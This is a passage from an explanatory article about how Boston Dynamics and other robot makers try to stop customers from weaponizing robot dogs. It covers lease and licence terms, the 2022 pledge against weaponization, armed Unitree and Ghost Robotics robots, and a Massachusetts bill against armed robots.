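A lease gives Boston Dynamics more power than a sale does. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, also dated 11 December 2025, the company keeps ownership of the robot and may repossess it "wherever found" after a serious breach. It can also act on credible information that a customer intends to break an important term, so an announcement like MSCHF's could be enough. The terms of sale do not let the company take a robot back, and the ban on weapons ends the licence only after a customer has used the robot in a way it prohibits.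 But a buyer who loses the licence may find that the $74,500 robot no longer walks.

The argument for this control is that a ban on weapons needs a penalty that matters to the person breaking it, and losing a warranty is unlikely to deter someone who arms a robot. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of robot dogs, warned in its terms only that its warranty would not cover damage from "unauthorised modification", according to The Independent. A robot dog that appeared to be a modified Unitree model had recently turned up at a Russian arms fair with a grenade launcher.

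Gizmodo argued that Boston Dynamics' own commitment "really doesn't mean much once the robots leave their facilities." Revoking the customer's licence is the company's best response, but only a partial one, because Boston Dynamics first has to learn of the misuse. If revocation is as slow as Perry described, it could not stop a single attack or even an afternoon's livestream. It would work better against a customer who planned to keep using an armed robot for months.

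MSCHF's case also shows how a maker could abuse the power to disable a robot. Boston Dynamics made the robot and was also the target of the artwork. A company in that position can decide that a critic's project is intimidating and disable the robot without going to court. The critic could sue in Massachusetts, where the terms require all disputes to be heard, but would have no working robot in the meantime. The company might also be more lenient with its larger customers. When Gizmodo asked whether certain police uses would break its rules, the company did not answer directly.

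The ban on weapons is easier to defend than the ban on intimidation, because anyone can see whether a robot is carrying a gun, while deciding whether it has intimidated somebody takes judgement. The terms of sale let Boston Dynamics make that judgement and disable the robot without notice. Under the lease, the company must give ten days' written notice before cancelling. A buyer accused of intimidation could reasonably ask for the same notice when nobody is in immediate danger.

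## From the paintball event to the 2022 pledge against weaponized robots

From June 2020, before MSCHF owned a Spot, Boston Dynamics' terms of sale required buyers not to arm the robot or use it to harm or intimidate anyone. The company relied on those terms when it condemned the paintball event. On 6 October 2022, about twenty months after the livestream, it joined five other robotics firms in a public pledge not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. Some journalists connected the pledge with MSCHF, but Boston Dynamics attributed it to people who had armed robots much more recently.

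### What the open letter added

The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) includes the full text of the pledge.

The six firms promised not to weaponize their robots or the software they developed for them, and not to support anyone else who did. Unlike Boston Dynamics' terms of sale, which had restricted its customers, the letter restricted the companies themselves. Because the promise covered software, it also ruled out writing code to aim a gun, even if the firm never mounted one itself.

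The firms also promised to review customers' plans "when possible", as Boston Dynamics already did, and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. They admitted that their commitment was "not enough to fully address these risks" and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

The signatories made one large exception, writing that they did not object to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use to defend themselves". They did not define "existing technologies", which presumably include military drones and bomb-squad robots. It is unclear whether the exception would allow an army to put a rifle on a new commercial robot dog.

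Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) called "when possible" the phrase in the letter most likely to make readers sceptical. It added that a company preparing to arm its robots would say this sort of thing. That remark is unfair, because a company that breaks a public promise is worse off than one that never made it. But the letter set no penalty for breaking the pledge and named nobody to check whether the firms kept it.

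### The case for a link with MSCHF

On the day of the letter, Seitz recalled the paintball event as a glimpse of how dangerous an armed Spot could be. Gizmodo Australia quoted Boston Dynamics' 2021 statement about MSCHF and wrote that the new letter "once again appeared to call out tinkerers". Both journalists made the connection between the event and the letter themselves. Seitz also printed a company statement that dated the policy against weaponization to Spot's launch in 2020, before the paintball event, which is evidence against the idea that MSCHF inspired the policy.

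The letter also repeated an argument from the 2021 dispute, when Perry said that people who thought Spot was there to hurt them would miss what it was good for. The six firms wrote that weaponized robots would harm public trust and so reduce the technology's benefits. In June 2020, before MSCHF had a robot, Perry had already told the Associated Press that "the key goal for us is to make sure people trust robots," in an interview carried in the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*.

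A better clue is that the letter's signatories included "those of us who have spoken on this issue in the past". Boston Dynamics was surely one of them, and its condemnation of MSCHF was its most prominent statement on the subject. The paintball event was therefore part of the letter's background, even if it did not prompt it.

The letter's promise of technical safeguards also links it faintly to the paintball event. *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, a 2021 post on a forum belonging to Open Robotics, had called for such safeguards, and Open Robotics later signed the letter. But one user's post is little evidence of why the organisation signed, and engineers could easily have had the same idea independently of the MSCHF event.

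### Why the timing points elsewhere

The signatories attributed their "renewed urgency" to public concern "in recent months" about a small number of people who had publicized "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots". This description would fit MSCHF except for the timing, since few people in October 2022 would call an event from February 2021 recent.

Boston Dynamics repeated the phrase "in recent months" in a blog post the same morning and added, "This is not a new priority for us." Playter told Axios by email that he was worried about "recent increases" in such efforts by individuals. Neither he nor the blog post mentioned MSCHF.

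Playter came closer to describing MSCHF in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI. Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, said that people were mounting dangerous weapons on robots, often to make "a sensational, viral social media video reminiscent of fictionalized movie characters". MSCHF had certainly wanted to go viral, but "dangerous weapons" fits a rifle better than a paintball gun, and he again named nobody.

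The company's silence about MSCHF is only weak evidence, because naming the group would have given it more publicity. The trade press was also wary of giving such projects attention. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, refused to link to videos of armed robots to avoid promoting them.

### Rifles and viral videos

Two developments after the livestream explain the 2022 letter better than the paintball gun does. One came in October 2021, when the American company Ghost Robotics showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army. The rifle came from Sword International, which advertised an effective range of 1,200 metres, and had a thermal camera and a 30x optical zoom. Ghost Robotics said that it did not make such equipment and was "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots."

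Seitz thought the letter was criticizing Ghost Robotics. The two companies do differ, but the passage he relied on is about makeshift efforts by a few people, which does not describe a product displayed at a military trade show a year earlier. The exception for national defence may also have covered Ghost's customers. Ghost is more likely to have influenced the decision to write a joint letter. In its *FAQ*, Boston Dynamics explains that some companies in the industry had no policy against weaponization, and that it hoped "strength in our numbers" would persuade lawmakers to act.

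The videos of 2022 fit the wording much better. In July a video appeared of a Unitree robot dog firing a gun, and Military Times reported that Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike manufacturer, had equipped it. The armed robot dog at the Russian arms fair was probably the M-81, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs* (2025) describes as a modified Unitree that Russia unveiled in 2022. Crowe described several videos from the preceding months of people strapping high-powered guns to legged robots, and wrote that some of the robots came from the companies that signed the letter.

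A photo caption in Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* lists Spot among the robots shown in videos of unauthorized modifications, though this could refer only to MSCHF's Spot.

These videos were recent, showed real firearms, and involved more than one manufacturer, which would explain why six companies acted together in October 2022. If MSCHF had been the main cause, Boston Dynamics would have had little reason to wait twenty months, and the other five little reason to join in. Dealing with MSCHF, a customer that armed a Spot and ignored the company's objections, may still have made Boston Dynamics quicker to take the videos seriously, but no company statement supports this.

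### The Massachusetts bill

Boston Dynamics followed the letter's appeal to lawmakers by working on legislation in its home state, Massachusetts. In 2023 the company announced that it had helped develop a bill against armed robots with two state legislators, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore, along with civil rights advocates and others in the industry. By June 2024 Brendan Schulman, its vice president of policy, was discussing bills in three states, according to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024).

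MSCHF's event probably did not start this legislative effort either. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports that legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The bill also restricts police use of drones, so that count may include older proposals about surveillance.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The Massachusetts House passed the current version 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026. A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in prison. The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under contract. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody's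 life was in immediate danger.

The bill would be much stronger than Boston Dynamics' contract. It would apply to every brand of robot and punish the person who armed it, who might not care about losing a warranty or a software licence. It also avoids the vague word "intimidate" and would instead prohibit using a robot to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain someone.

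MSCHF held its event in New York, where a Massachusetts law would not apply, but the event is a useful test case for the bill. The bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury, and its examples include "kinetic impact projectiles", which usually means projectiles such as rubber bullets. A prosecutor might argue that paintballs qualify, and MSCHF could reply that the gun was designed for a game. But the bill also lets the state attorney general grant waivers for education or entertainment. An art group could apply for one, and the attorney general, rather than the company being mocked, would decide whether the show could go ahead.

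Representatives of Boston Dynamics testified for the Senate's version in July 2025. On 20 July 2026, when the law firm Mintz published *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), the House bill was under review in the Senate's Ways and Means Committee and had until 31 July to pass in the formal session. It is unclear whether the bill got any further. Mintz also describes a California bill that passed both chambers unanimously in 2024 but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, who thought it would restrict the police too much.

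### Unitree's robots in military exercises

The pledge has had little visible effect on what armies do with Unitree's robots. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, reported for Reuters that Chinese state television had shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise. ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers* identifies the robots as Unitree B1s carrying assault rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodia, about two years after the pledge. According to Kharon, a Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes".

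Unitree answered in August 2025 that it had "always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. If so, it may have kept its promise not to arm the robots itself, but it had also promised not to support others who did and to review its customers' plans when possible. It could have asked about those plans if it sold the robots directly to the army or a military supplier, but may not have known about them if the robots came through an ordinary dealer. The pledge's exception for existing national defence technologies gives Unitree another excuse, though a weak one, since a B1 carrying a rifle hardly qualified in 2022.

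Unitree's prices also make it hard to check customers. Its Go2 robot dog costs $1,600, about a fiftieth of the $74,500 that Spot cost in 2021, and ThreatBeat reports that Amazon carries the company's consumer models. Boston Dynamics can interview somebody who wants to spend $74,500, but a company that sells robots through an online shop cannot interview every buyer.

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. Jason Fiorillo, Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer, described the listing to a congressional subcommittee that month (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). He was testifying against a competitor that had signed his company's pledge. He also identified a robot dog with a flamethrower, sold by a company called Throwflame, as a rebranded Unitree.

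American forces have also tested armed robot dogs. Playter told the Senate forum that his company had noticed "with some surprise" a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog with an M72 rocket launcher. According to 24/7 Wall St., the US military tested a Ghost Robotics dog in October 2024 with an AI-controlled gun turret for shooting down drones.

### MSCHF's forecast

MSCHF was right that armies would put guns on robot dogs. The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) reports that by August 2025 Chinese state television was promoting gun-carrying "wolf" robots that could fire precise shots and replace soldiers in dangerous conditions. China displayed such robots in a military parade the next month.

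The forecast was less accurate about Spot. MSCHF had said the police and the military would "definitely" use that robot to murder people, but there appears to be no reported case of an armed Spot being used to attack a person. The best-known armed robot dogs have come from Unitree, which did not need to charm the public into accepting them, and from Ghost Robotics, which sells openly to armed forces. Most known examples are exercises, tests and displays, so calling "remote-operated dogs of war" commonplace would be an exaggeration.

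MSCHF's fear of someone pulling a trigger from somewhere else was already realistic at the time of the livestream, but remote killing did not require a robot dog. Three months earlier, in November 2020, Israeli agents assassinated the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun in a parked vehicle. Military Times mentioned the case in its article on the pledge and noted that the operator was more than a thousand miles away.

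Military funding also did not reliably predict who would arm a robot. Greenberg had treated the Pentagon's early support for Boston Dynamics as a hint about Spot's real purpose. The Chinese army has armed Unitree's products, yet Martina found that the company had based its most successful robot dogs on research that the US Army helped to fund.

### Boston Dynamics' policy since 2022

Boston Dynamics has kept its ban on weapons while selling more openly to armed forces. The company confirms in its FAQ that the military uses its robots, "but only in non-weaponized applications" such as inspecting hazardous places, rescue and logistics. It also forbids customers to configure a Spot to hold a weapon, so even an empty gun mount might break the rules. It has lost business by applying the policy, as when it gave up the sale to a police supplier over flash-bang grenades.

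Boston Dynamics has changed more in how it talks about military use. In 2021 Perry played down the company's military past. In June 2026 Fiorillo told Congress that advanced mobile robots were "dual-use", meaning that they had both civilian and military value, and that agile robots would eventually be useful on the battlefield. He presented this as a reason for the government to support American manufacturers against Chinese ones. The testimony doesn't contradict the pledge, since an unarmed robot can look for bombs or guard a base, but it would have supported MSCHF's manifesto much better than a dance video.

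Boston Dynamics has made less progress on technical safeguards. Playter told the Senate forum that the company had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that somebody had armed it, and had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking". This is probably difficult partly because Spot is designed to carry other companies' equipment, so extra weight on its back doesn't necessarily mean it is carrying a gun. Playter suggested that the government fund research or offer a prize. The Massachusetts bill would help a little by allowing waivers for people who need to arm robots to test such systems.

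He also explained why an emergency stop button is not a simple solution. A robot that loses power on a staircase could fall on somebody below. If anyone could press the button, a suspect could disable a police robot. To restrict its use, the manufacturer would have to decide who could press it and keep others from gaining access.

Even a perfect safeguard on Spot would not prevent the misuse of other companies' robots. Unitree had more than 60 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023, according to ThreatBeat. Fiorillo testified that Spot had dominated sales to researchers from 2020 to 2022, before cheaper Chinese robots flooded that market, and that police or other public safety agencies in at least five states had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs. Someone who wanted to repeat MSCHF's project could now buy a robot for $1,600 without accepting Boston Dynamics' terms.

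Government restrictions may reverse some of this in the United States. In August 2026, Unitree's main North American distributor announced it would start making its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). More American buyers could then buy from manufacturers that have promised to screen customers, but only if the new manufacturers make the same promise.
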